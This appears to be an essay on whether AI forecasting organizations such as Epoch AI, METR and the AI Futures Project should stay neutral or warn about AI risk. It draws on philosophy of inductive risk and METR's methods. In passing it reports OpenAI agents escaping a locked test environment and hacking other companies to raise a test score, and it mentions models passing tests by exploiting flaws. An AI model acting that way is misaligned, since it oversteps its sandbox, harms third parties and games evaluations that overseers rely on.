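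Rudner (1953) gave the classic version in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and much less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. They could use physics to help estimate the probability, but not to decide how low it had to be.

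A simple calculation shows how this works for a forecaster deciding whether to issue a warning. It uses the rule of choosing the action with the best expected result, which Jeffrey (1956) called the Bayes criterion in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, C_false the loss from warning about a danger that isn't real, and C_miss the loss from staying silent about one that is. Assume for simplicity that being right causes no loss.

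- The expected cost of warning is (1 − *p*) × C_false.
- The expected cost of silence is *p* × C_miss.

Warning is the better choice when the first is smaller than the second, which is to say when

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed warning and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for warning is 1/2, so a forecaster should warn only when the danger is more likely than not. If a missed warning is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a missed warning, it rises to 0.8. Suppose three forecasters each hold one of these views, agree completely about the evidence, and put the probability of some danger at 20%. Only the one who thinks a missed warning is nine times as bad should issue a warning.

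Forecasters can't work out from data on chips or benchmarks how bad a false alarm is relative to a miss. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure diseases will consider a false alarm very harmful because it could delay the cures, while someone who fears extinction will consider a miss far worse. If a miss is 999,999 times as bad, the threshold for sounding the alarm is a probability of one in a million, and the forecaster should sound it almost constantly. But people stop listening to constant alarms, so the harm of a false alarm has to include the damage it does to later warnings.

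Sevilla's remark that the evidence about risk was too weak to write about therefore looks less neutral. A researcher who requires equally strong evidence for dangerous and harmless trends is treating the two kinds of mistake as about equally harmful in both cases. That may be the right policy, but it rests on a judgment about harm, and people who are very worried about AI would judge differently.

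Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), extended the argument from the final conclusion to the earlier stages of research. She found inductive risk in choosing a method and in classifying and interpreting data. One of her examples is animal research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer. Some animals that receive no dioxin also get cancer, so researchers have to decide how large a difference between the groups counts as real. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives (harmless chemicals that look dangerous) but more false negatives (dangerous chemicals that look harmless). To reduce both kinds of error at once, researchers need a better experiment, such as one with more animals.

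AI forecasters make comparable choices. If METR based its time horizons on an 80% success rate instead of 50%, every model's horizon would be shorter, and a casual reader would find the same models less impressive. An evaluator who discovers that a model passed a test by exploiting a flaw in it has to decide whether that counts as a success. A minister who sees only the final chart can't see these decisions. Douglas rejects the idea that scientists can leave all the consequences to the people who use their work, because those people never learn about many of the risks the scientists took. She adds that people treat scientists as authorities, so a scientist's mistaken statement can do foreseeable damage.

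### Reporting probabilities instead

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably, but not certainly, free of active virus. A physician wants to give it to a child, and a veterinarian wants to give it to a pet monkey. The evidence may be strong enough to justify giving it to the monkey but not to the child, so a scientist who simply declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong advice. If the scientist instead gives both of them the same probability, each can decide by considering how bad each possible mistake would be.

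The answer suits AI forecasters well because they have an even wider range of users. An investor, a regulator and a campaigner stand to lose different things if a forecast is wrong, and no single verdict could serve all three. If Epoch states that a model has a 72% chance of being more capable than a rival, it doesn't have to decide whether 72% is high enough for any particular purpose. In the calculation above, Epoch supplies *p* and its readers supply C_false and C_miss. This is probably Epoch's best philosophical defense.

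Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is *p*, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, which requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he acknowledged that his own view requires a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses, and that it would be very difficult to put into practice. He also acknowledged that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. Jeffrey allowed that such difficulties might defeat his account, though he thought they would not save Rudner's.

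Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) made the reply more practical. Researchers who cannot give a trustworthy probability can hedge by giving a range, showing results from several models, or stating what follows *if* some doubtful assumption holds. If they know very little, they can say so. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers which consequences of a policy are possible and which she can rule out, admits that she can't forecast further, and lets elected officials decide how much risk to accept.

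He wants this because he thinks that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts who slip their own values into their findings. The same applies to personal decisions, because people can't properly run their own lives on facts that already contain someone else's moral judgments. This is a better argument for Epoch's neutrality than the fear of alienating skeptics. Even if every reader tolerated a campaigning forecaster, Epoch's researchers would still have no special right to decide how much risk from AI everyone else should bear.

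Betz also quotes Douglas's answer to hedging, which is that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and somebody has to judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that researchers can keep weakening a statement until it is beyond reasonable doubt, like the statement that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. They can, but few statements about the future are still useful when weakened that far. "AI may or may not automate AI research within ten years" is certain, but a minister could not act on it. To be useful, forecasters have to make claims that are less certain, and they then have to choose how much risk of error to accept.

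Betz's view is unfashionable. Stamenkovic (2024) observed that philosophers of science have shifted toward giving moral and political values more influence in all phases of research. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agreed with critics that Rudner's argument had gaps but defended his conclusion, arguing that for practical reasons science advisers can't avoid value judgments. For example, a forecaster with only a vague sense that an event is fairly unlikely may have to enter a single number in a form. Both 10% and 25% might be honest answers, and thinking about what readers will do with the number can easily determine which one the forecaster chooses.

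### Choosing questions and headlines

Even if every figure Epoch AI publishes came with an accurate statement of its uncertainty, the organization would still have to choose what to study, and it does not claim to choose neutrally. It says it has "an opinionated view" of which questions matter most, and credits this view with leading it early to topics such as the scarcity of training data. It also prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, especially in government.

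Rudner thought the choice of topic was a weak example of values in science. His opponents could reply that a scientist picks a problem before the scientific work begins, so the choice doesn't affect whether the answer is correct. That reply is fair for a single finding, but it works less well for an organization meant to inform the public, because what the public learns depends heavily on which questions the organization picks. If one forecaster studied only the economic benefits of AI and another studied only its use in crime, their readers would form very different impressions of whether AI development should speed up, even if neither forecaster ever published a false or badly hedged number.

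Choosing a headline raises the same problem within a single dataset. Epoch's figures on new AI computing capacity support both the headline that the amount added each quarter doubles every nine months and the headline that growth has slowed sharply since 2023. The first sounds like a reason to hurry, whether to invest or to regulate, and the second sounds like a reason to relax. Error bars don't help with the choice, because both headlines are true.

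Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, accepts that values are essential for deciding which questions are significant and which evidence is relevant, but holds that these choices belong to society. He proposes that advisers state the values as separate premises, or treat them as a commission from someone else, without endorsing them. Advisers can then develop several policy packages for different social goals. A forecaster following this advice might write that current evidence justifies a warning for anyone who considers a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm, but not for anyone who considers them equally bad. Betz would accept that sentence because its writer endorses neither ratio. He points out that Douglas also recommends this kind of conditional statement.

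The objection from inductive risk defeats the claim that a forecaster can work without values, but Epoch never quite made that claim. Its wish to improve public understanding is itself a value, and an organization can hold that value while taking no side on acceleration. Still, as the objection implies, declining to recommend policies is the easy part of being neutral. A forecaster who wants to be neutral also has to explain its choice of topics and present the less dramatic reading of its data along with the more dramatic one.

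### Two bodies that inform without recommending

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has tried to maintain a similar neutrality since 1988, when two United Nations bodies set it up to assess climate science for governments. The principles that the IPCC (1998) adopted require its reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", but allow them to deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. The IPCC (2018) describes its assessments as relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

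The IPCC has fairly detailed ways of putting this into practice. Its principles provide for reports to represent differing scientific views, the option Epoch's divided managers passed over. Betz also praises its guidance on uncertainty, under which authors should claim no more precision than their level of knowledge allows. The guidance distinguishes six levels. At the lowest, scientists barely understand a process and should simply report that. In the middle, they may know only whether a quantity will rise or fall, or only its rough size. At the highest, they can give a full probability distribution.

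The IPCC's neutrality is still disputed. In 2001 it introduced the "burning embers" diagram, which uses bands of color to show how serious various harms become as the planet warms. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it was too conservative about when dangerous effects might begin. When governments met to approve the summary of a later version, the United Kingdom, supported by Slovenia, proposed removing all the dotted lines so that the diagram would appear scientifically neutral. Pielke himself accuses the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology.

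Some climate scientists have also criticized the IPCC for being too cautious. They argued that its 2007 report did policymakers a disservice by leaving out some of the more extreme and uncertain projections of sea-level rise. Someone planning defenses for a coastal city may care more about a small chance of a several-meter rise than about the best estimate. Leaving out such projections treats a false alarm as worse than a missed danger. A neutral AI forecaster who stays quiet about unlikely disasters until the evidence is solid makes the same choice, perhaps without noticing.

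The closest counterpart in AI is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organizations, and had full discretion over its content. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, which is again the choice between a false alarm and a miss. They may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report summarizes the evidence but makes no specific policy recommendations, leaving governments to set the threshold for action.

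They still had to choose which questions to cover. After extensive consultation, they narrowed the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. The previous edition had also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts. Someone who thinks biased software is the most urgent problem with AI could reasonably see the narrower scope as taking a side, even though the writers announced the change openly and recommend nothing.

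The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also expresses his own opinions. Before the AI summit in India in February 2026, he said that AI was advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks, and that it was therefore up to policymakers to act, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. Epoch also lets its staff express their own opinions. In both cases, readers have to distinguish the institution's views from the individual's, and they won't always succeed.

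Both bodies are good precedents for Epoch's refusal to recommend policies, but poor ones for its reluctance to discuss risk, because governments set them up to assess risk. Anson Ho of Epoch was in the writing group for the 2026 report, and Sevilla and Denain were among its informal reviewers. Evidently they could contribute to a long public document about the dangers of AI without joining a campaign.

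The two bodies have an advantage over Epoch because governments assigned them their subject. Their authors can study the dangers of climate change or AI without having to justify that choice as their own. Such an assignment is close to what Carrier means by a commission. Epoch takes some commissions from clients, but it mostly decides for itself what the public needs to know about AI, and donors with opinions on the matter largely fund that work.

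## The case for loyalty to a safety mission

Epoch AI chooses projects mainly for their value to public understanding, regardless of whether they speed AI up or slow it down. People who want forecasters to be loyal to a safety mission think this is the wrong test. If AI could kill everyone or leave people permanently powerless, they argue, a benchmark or report should be judged by whether it makes that outcome more likely, even if its purpose is good.

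The worry behind this argument became much more common in 2026. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and until then a leading supporter of acceleration, said that developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to prepare.

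A week later, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it (Mowshowitz 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Still, Epoch now takes no side on a question that many of the people building AI consider urgent.

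### Speeding up AI without meaning to

The critic who questioned Sevilla online thought that Epoch was accelerating AI in several ways, whatever it intended. An investor who reads that AI may soon do a large share of all paid work has a reason to invest more in it, and that money buys chips. A developer who reads a study of bottlenecks learns whether electricity, chips or data will run short first, and can start on that problem sooner. A benchmark gives developers a score to raise. The critic also assumed that nobody yet knows how to make very advanced AI safe. If both claims are right, Epoch's work leaves less time to learn how before such AI is built.

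Some of Epoch AI's clients pay for this kind of knowledge. Epoch lists a 2025 project for the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities on trends in scaling up reinforcement learning, which trains AI models by trial and error.

Sevilla thinks the gain in understanding is worth some acceleration. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, defended Epoch on similar grounds. He thought a well-informed public generally makes AI less risky, though he was much less sure that FrontierMath had been a good idea.

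The two sides mostly disagree about amounts. Suppose a forecaster believes that each year advanced AI is delayed would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point. A benchmark that brings advanced AI forward by a week would add about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and would be worth building only if it led governments, companies or the public to make decisions that removed more risk than that. Nobody has measured either amount, and reasonable people could disagree about both by a factor of a hundred. A forecaster loyal to a safety mission would still have to attempt the comparison, whereas Epoch only has to ask whether the benchmark will improve public understanding.

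After the FrontierMath affair, Epoch promised to give AI companies equal access to future benchmarks. This is a good remedy for unfairness, since no company could prepare for a test that its rivals had never seen. But it could speed up AI development more than giving access to one company, because several companies could use the benchmark to improve their models. An organization with a safety mission would more likely keep the problems to itself, run the tests and publish only the scores.

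The acceleration argument also depends on acceleration being bad, which Matthew Barnett of Mechanize denies. He argues that faster AI development will bring medical and economic benefits sooner to people alive today, and that it won't predictably cause long-term harm large enough to outweigh those benefits. If he is right, a safety test would make a forecaster turn down useful work for no good reason. Supporters of loyalty have to defend their view of the risk, because pointing to Epoch's effects doesn't resolve this disagreement.

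They also have to explain why a safety mission would prevent acceleration. One LessWrong writer who was very critical of Epoch complained that people had founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the name of safety and had ended up greatly increasing the danger. Forecasters who want to warn people also can't control how their readers respond, and a warning about AI can persuade a politician that the technology is powerful without persuading him to slow it down. Vice President JD Vance read the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Shortly afterward, an interviewer asked him whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He said he didn't know, and worried that China would not pause too.

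These examples weaken the case for loyalty without refuting it. An organization that tries to avoid speeding up AI will sometimes speed it up anyway, but it should do so less often than one that doesn't try.

### What listeners infer from silence

Someone who agreed with the critic's complaint about the Epoch podcast said its silence about danger mattered because listeners would understandably conclude that these well-informed people weren't very worried, and so see no need to worry themselves. People who like to work everything out for themselves easily forget how much others rely on what experts seem to believe.

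For example, suppose a listener has no idea whether Epoch's staff are worried. She thinks worried staff would mention danger in four out of five such discussions, and unworried staff in only one out of five. After an episode with no mention of danger, her estimate that they are worried should fall from 50% to 20%. But if she knows that Epoch avoids the subject as a matter of policy, her estimate should stay at 50%. Epoch could therefore have solved much of the problem by explaining its policy on the podcast. Sevilla instead explained it in an online discussion thread, which most listeners probably never saw.

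Nanda did not think the silence did much harm. He argued that the podcast was very specialized and that most of its listeners had already heard the arguments about AI risk. He also thought it would be "annoying and preachy" if people worried about AI had to mention the danger in everything they produced. The critic's side agreed that not every episode needed a warning, but found it odd for Epoch never to give one. Another participant pointed out that many other well-informed people do worry in public. On this view, someone who notices that experts disagree has a reason to look into the matter, which is better than adopting Epoch's opinion.

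Nanda was probably right about the podcast, but his argument is less convincing when applied to the investors and officials who also use Epoch's work. The Right Questions (2026) argues that even many AI experts have never heard the main arguments for AI risk. Part of its evidence is that the leaders of AI companies expect transformative AI within a year or two, while ordinary researchers expect comparable AI around mid-century. This evidence is rather weak, since the researchers may know the arguments and reject them.

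Repeating arguments can also change the minds of people who already know them. In March 2026, researchers surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard University event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend, and the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted or whether the higher estimate was more accurate. But it does suggest that an audience's familiarity with the subject is a poor reason to say nothing.

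Epoch also speaks up more than it did in 2025. In their report on the Firefox attacks, Bogaart and colleagues wrote that they expected more attacks of this kind as freely downloadable models improve. That is a plain warning, though about a much smaller danger than the one the critic had in mind.

### The duty to warn

Most people accept that someone who knows of a serious danger should warn those it threatens, even if they lose something by doing so. Epoch would lose its reputation for neutrality, among other things, but people who think the danger is extreme consider that a small loss.

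Even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a warning if a missed warning would be much worse than a false alarm. In a February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in the AI safety community, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. Someone with that estimate should issue a warning if a missed warning would be more than three times as bad as a false alarm. Sevilla put the chance of AI being net bad for humans at 15%, so for him a missed warning would have to be nearly six times as bad. His figure includes outcomes much milder than extinction, but a director with his opinions could still reasonably decide that his organization should warn people.

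In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) uses a related argument against people who dismiss the risk altogether. He says they must either be confident that the risk is negligible or think that people should ignore a non-negligible risk. He finds both positions unreasonable and concludes that society should respond with caution and research. But his conclusion leaves open who should do what, and Epoch could reply that it is already doing some of the research.

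Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book discussed at Harvard, proposed a more demanding version of the duty. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he urged people to state their beliefs about the danger plainly and often, especially if they work in policy. He described a dinner at which he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest guest suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, was a much greater worry.

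Soares thinks that cautious messages can backfire because people notice when a speaker is holding something back. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would, roughly, have required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. One of its drafters thought it failed because it was slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians didn't believe that its supporters feared extinction, because nobody who did would ask for annual paperwork. He admits that the bill's failure fits both explanations. The response to his book is better evidence. He and his co-author asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But many AI experts and elected officials declined to comment, and praising a book is much easier than supporting a law.

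Some people who want forecasters to warn the public have also recommended policies. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the major powers agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, with a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, admitted to Axios that the audience would probably not listen, but thought it was "still good to recommend what would actually be good".

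One objection is that the duty to warn applies only to people who believe there is something to warn about. Soares himself says nobody should pretend to be more certain than they are. Epoch's managers disagreed with one another about the risk, so an alarming statement in Epoch's name would have misrepresented some of them. A supporter of loyalty can answer that donors should have funded people who did agree. But that is an argument for funding a different organization, and doesn't show that Epoch failed in its duty.

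Another objection is that one more general warning from Epoch would add little, whereas few organizations produce data that people on all sides use. This objection has become stronger as more people have spoken up. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no AI company had solved alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals that people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, warned that people would permanently lose control of superintelligence without better alignment and that most people could die, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

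Nanda's own position fits this division of labor. He signed "Pacing the Frontier", according to a copy of the signatory list that akrolsmir (2026) posted. Evidently someone can want the option of slowing AI down without thinking that every forecaster has to talk about it.

Forecasters could also help make general warnings more specific. After the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could end humanity, Fortune (2026) criticized him for offering broad ideas without telling ordinary people what to do. Epoch could at least measure particular dangers. Its duty to warn is therefore stronger when it has evidence that others lack, as with the Firefox attacks, than when it would only be adding its name to an opinion.

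### What loyalty would require in practice

An organization with a safety mission would need a way to turn down harmful projects. Epoch AI has published a list of questions it asks about possible partners, and none is about safety. They include whether the partner makes important decisions about AI, whether Epoch would learn something, whether it could publish the results, and whether the price is high enough. A project could meet all of these criteria and still help a company build dangerous AI sooner.

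Epoch does have some grounds for refusing such work. In 2025, Sevilla hesitated to test unreleased models for AI companies because confidentiality agreements might have prevented Epoch from sharing what it learned. His concern was secrecy rather than danger, but it could rule out some of the same projects. In Epoch's early days, its staff also dropped or cut work that they thought might draw attention to the wrong topics. But without a rule, outsiders can't predict when the staff will do this again.

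A useful safety test would probably include questions such as these:

- Would AI companies learn more from the result than governments and the public would?
- Would somebody else publish it soon anyway?
- Could the organization leave out the most dangerous details and keep most of the public benefit?

The last question matters most for research on bottlenecks and attacks. A forecaster could report that a model broke into a browser, and at what cost, without releasing the instructions. During the argument over Mechanize, one participant on the Effective Altruism Forum went further and proposed a competitor to Epoch that people could trust with "dual use" findings, which help both people trying to make AI safe and people trying to build it faster. Such an organization would presumably keep some of its best work private. Only a few insiders would then benefit from that work, whereas Epoch's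 founders wanted to reduce the gap between insiders and everyone else.

Even people who share a safety aim would often disagree about how to apply the test. One commenter on LessWrong considered only two kinds of safety research clearly beneficial, and was unsure whether evaluations of AI models and nearly all work on AI policy did more good than harm. A committee of such people might reject almost everything, while one that trusted the public to use information well might approve almost everything Epoch does now.

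Loyalty would also affect hiring. The participant who wanted a competitor argued that employees keep the skills and influence they gain from a job after they leave, so an employer should consider how candidates are likely to use them. The participant did not want to hire only people who expect advanced AI soon. Staff could disagree about the forecasts as long as they accepted certain standards of conduct, most importantly that they would not use what they had learned to start a company that speeds up AI.

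Another participant objected that such a contract would be onerous and probably illegal, and that strong social pressure would drive away independent-minded people, which could make the forecasts worse. An organization might do better to explain its aim clearly when it hires people and accept that some of them will change their minds.

Finally, a loyal organization would talk about risk, though it would not have to claim that everyone will die. One commenter who disagreed with Soares suggested that people could still confidently make the milder claim that the threat to humanity's survival is real and society should do more about it. The organization would also have to explain its numbers. Axios pointed out that a researcher who mentions a 10% chance of doom may be expressing enormous uncertainty, while an ordinary person hears a risk that nobody would accept from a plane or a drug.

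A forecaster can make such statements and still spend most of its time on research. The AI Futures Project describes itself as mainly a research organization, even though it has proposed delaying superintelligence.

### Loyalty without slanted findings

Few supporters of loyalty want forecasters to slant their estimates. Soares asks people to report the danger as they see it, which rules out exaggeration as well as understatement. Slanted estimates would also harm safety. A donor who trusted a forecast five years too early would abandon research that had time to succeed, and a government that prepared for the wrong year might not listen to forecasters again.

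A forecaster who chooses the most alarming of several accurate figures is harder to judge. In *AI Risk timelines*, Colbourn (2026) argued in January that forecasters' headlines should give the year by which there is a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what humans can. At the time, most forecasters led with the year by which the chance reaches 50%. He estimated a 10% chance of AGI in 2026 alone and thought governments should treat that year as their deadline for a treaty.

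Colbourn has a point, because people who plan for disasters should care about bad outcomes that are fairly unlikely, and a median hides them. A forecaster could consistently believe that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in 2026 and a median arrival date of 2033. But a reader who saw only "2026" in the headline would probably think the forecaster expected AGI that year. Publishing both dates together avoids this misunderstanding and still gives the warning. Leading with the 10% date for dangers but the median for benefits would be slanted, even if every number were right.

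An organization can also slant its work by leaving things out. In October 2026, Stewart listed among Epoch's new findings that cyber incidents had stayed flat since the release of Claude Fable 5. The more worrying Firefox result came a month later. An organization with a safety mission would have had a stronger reason to publish the Firefox result than the finding about flat incidents. It could guard against this temptation by choosing questions for their importance to safety and promising, before it knows the answers, to publish them.

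## The case for an open safety aim with public methods

Even if a forecasting organization promises to publish unwelcome answers, outsiders have to trust it, because they can't see which answers it left out. People who hold the third position want readers to need as little trust as possible. They argue that an organization can say it exists to reduce risk and still be believed if it lets outsiders check its data, methods and conflicts of interest.

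Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made a version of this argument in her own name in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She urged outside evaluators of AI companies to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Other scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying outright, but they could read the evidence and form their own views on hard questions rather than trust METR's judgment. They could also use the evidence to judge the evaluators. If a team publishes only a general verdict on a company, it is very hard to tell whether the team investigated properly or the company picked a friendly team.

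The argument holds even if METR's staff are biased, as long as they publish enough for others to detect a biased result and somebody has the skill and the motive to look.

### METR's aim and its chart

METR wants its evidence on AI's risks and safeguards to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes, and it warns that humanity could lose control of systems more capable than people. It also expects that such systems could do enormous good, and its mission doesn't mention slowing AI down. In an older description of its work, METR called it "robustly good for civilization" to understand the dangers of AI and how high the risk is. Epoch AI similarly bets that more knowledge leads to better decisions on average. The main difference is that METR chooses what to measure based on its relevance to danger.

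Besides measuring what AI models can do, METR prototyped an approach in which developers strengthen their safeguards as their models' measured abilities grow. Many AI companies have since adopted policies based on this idea.

To compute its trend, METR starts with the S-shaped curve that it fits for each model. One can write the curve as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time the task takes a skilled human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time, which METR originally put at about seven months. At that rate, a horizon of one hour grows to about 3.3 hours in a year.

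Many people who don't share METR's worries use its chart. Engineers and businesspeople repost it, and a developer who wants AI sooner can treat a steep line as good news. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post on LessWrong, complained that the chart had "ruled AI discourse" in 2025, but still favored the measure because the length of the tasks that AI can do bears directly on automation and the economy. An investor or a labor economist could want the figure for the same reason. Wide use doesn't prove trust, since people also repost charts that happen to suit them, but METR's declared aim clearly hasn't limited its audience to people who agree with it.

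### What outsiders found when they checked

METR's critics have found real weaknesses. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the task set contained only 14 tasks that take a human between one and four hours, the range that mattered for the best models of 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. The author also doubted that the S-shaped curve was right for the data. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticized the wide margins of error and accused METR of presenting them misleadingly. It also claimed that METR had not tested two popular coding agents, until a commenter pointed out that METR had done so and found no difference.

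In November 2026, an outsider went further and reran the analysis. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, looked at how METR decides how long a task takes a human. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the average as exact. It ignores failed attempts, and where nobody succeeded it uses a rough estimate. ErnestScribbler carried these uncertainties through to the final figures:

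- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error in the human times, as large as the spread between different people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For GPT-5, which METR put at 2 hours and 17 minutes, that would mean anything from one hour to more than five.

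The chart is more reliable for judging how fast AI is improving than for judging how long a task GPT-5 can do. If every human time is too short by the same factor, every model's horizon is too short by that factor as well, so the whole trend line moves down without changing its slope.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster. The horizons of recent models would then be too low compared with those of older ones, and true progress would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and asked METR for the data.

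These checks also give a little evidence about slant. People who fail at a task would mostly have needed more time, so by leaving them out METR made the tasks look shorter and the models weaker. An organization trying to frighten people would be unlikely to choose that method. One choice doesn't settle whether METR is slanted, but METR had published enough for an outsider to notice it.

This argument has two limits. All three critics published on LessWrong, where many readers share METR's worries, and a government official who distrusts METR may not trust them either. Complete openness would also spoil the measurement, because companies can prepare for tasks they have seen, so an organization with public methods would still have to keep some tasks private.

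### The AI Futures Project as forecaster and advocate

The AI Futures Project is just as open about its aim, but it also argues for policies, and it published its 2027 forecast with a call for a slowdown. METR makes no such call with its chart, which mainly describes existing models.

Combining forecasting with campaigning makes the forecast easier to doubt. The case for an urgent slowdown is stronger if superhuman AI is close, so readers who oppose a slowdown have a reason to suspect the forecast date. The suspicion may be unfair, since Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues may well campaign because of what they expect, as most people would want forecasters to do. But readers can't tell from the date alone whether the forecast came before the campaign, so they have to look at how the forecasters arrived at it.

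The project did fairly well on this in November. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic moved the forecast most. Readers who distrust that estimate can use the later dates that the project gave from simpler extrapolations, but they can't check the estimate itself.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

That estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. Cotra wants outsiders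 to be able to judge such evidence for themselves.

Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Companies have an ordinary commercial motive for doing this, but someone who fears a race to build dangerous AI could want the same redactions. A safety aim can therefore be a reason for secrecy, which is awkward for a position that depends on openness. Readers also can't easily tell which motive was behind a particular redaction.

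METR's terms have varied from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but readers learn rather little about the effect of a veto from a published review, because a veto matters most for reviews that are never published.

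METR has at least shown that it will contradict a company it depends on for access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low. But it said the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also keeps some information secret. METR (2026) described a policy that sorts information into six levels, from public to known only to the few researchers directly involved. It covers relationships with AI companies, policy work and funding, all of which a suspicious reader would want to know about.

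### The attack on METR's independence

METR became much more controversial in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access.

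By then the White House wanted the industry to find ways to police itself, and companies were considering which evaluators to trust. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing groups were too closely tied to the top AI companies. Critics singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism. METR had investigated the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked into other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board soon afterward. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

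METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies, and a spokesperson said Christiano joined the board only after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluate their models.

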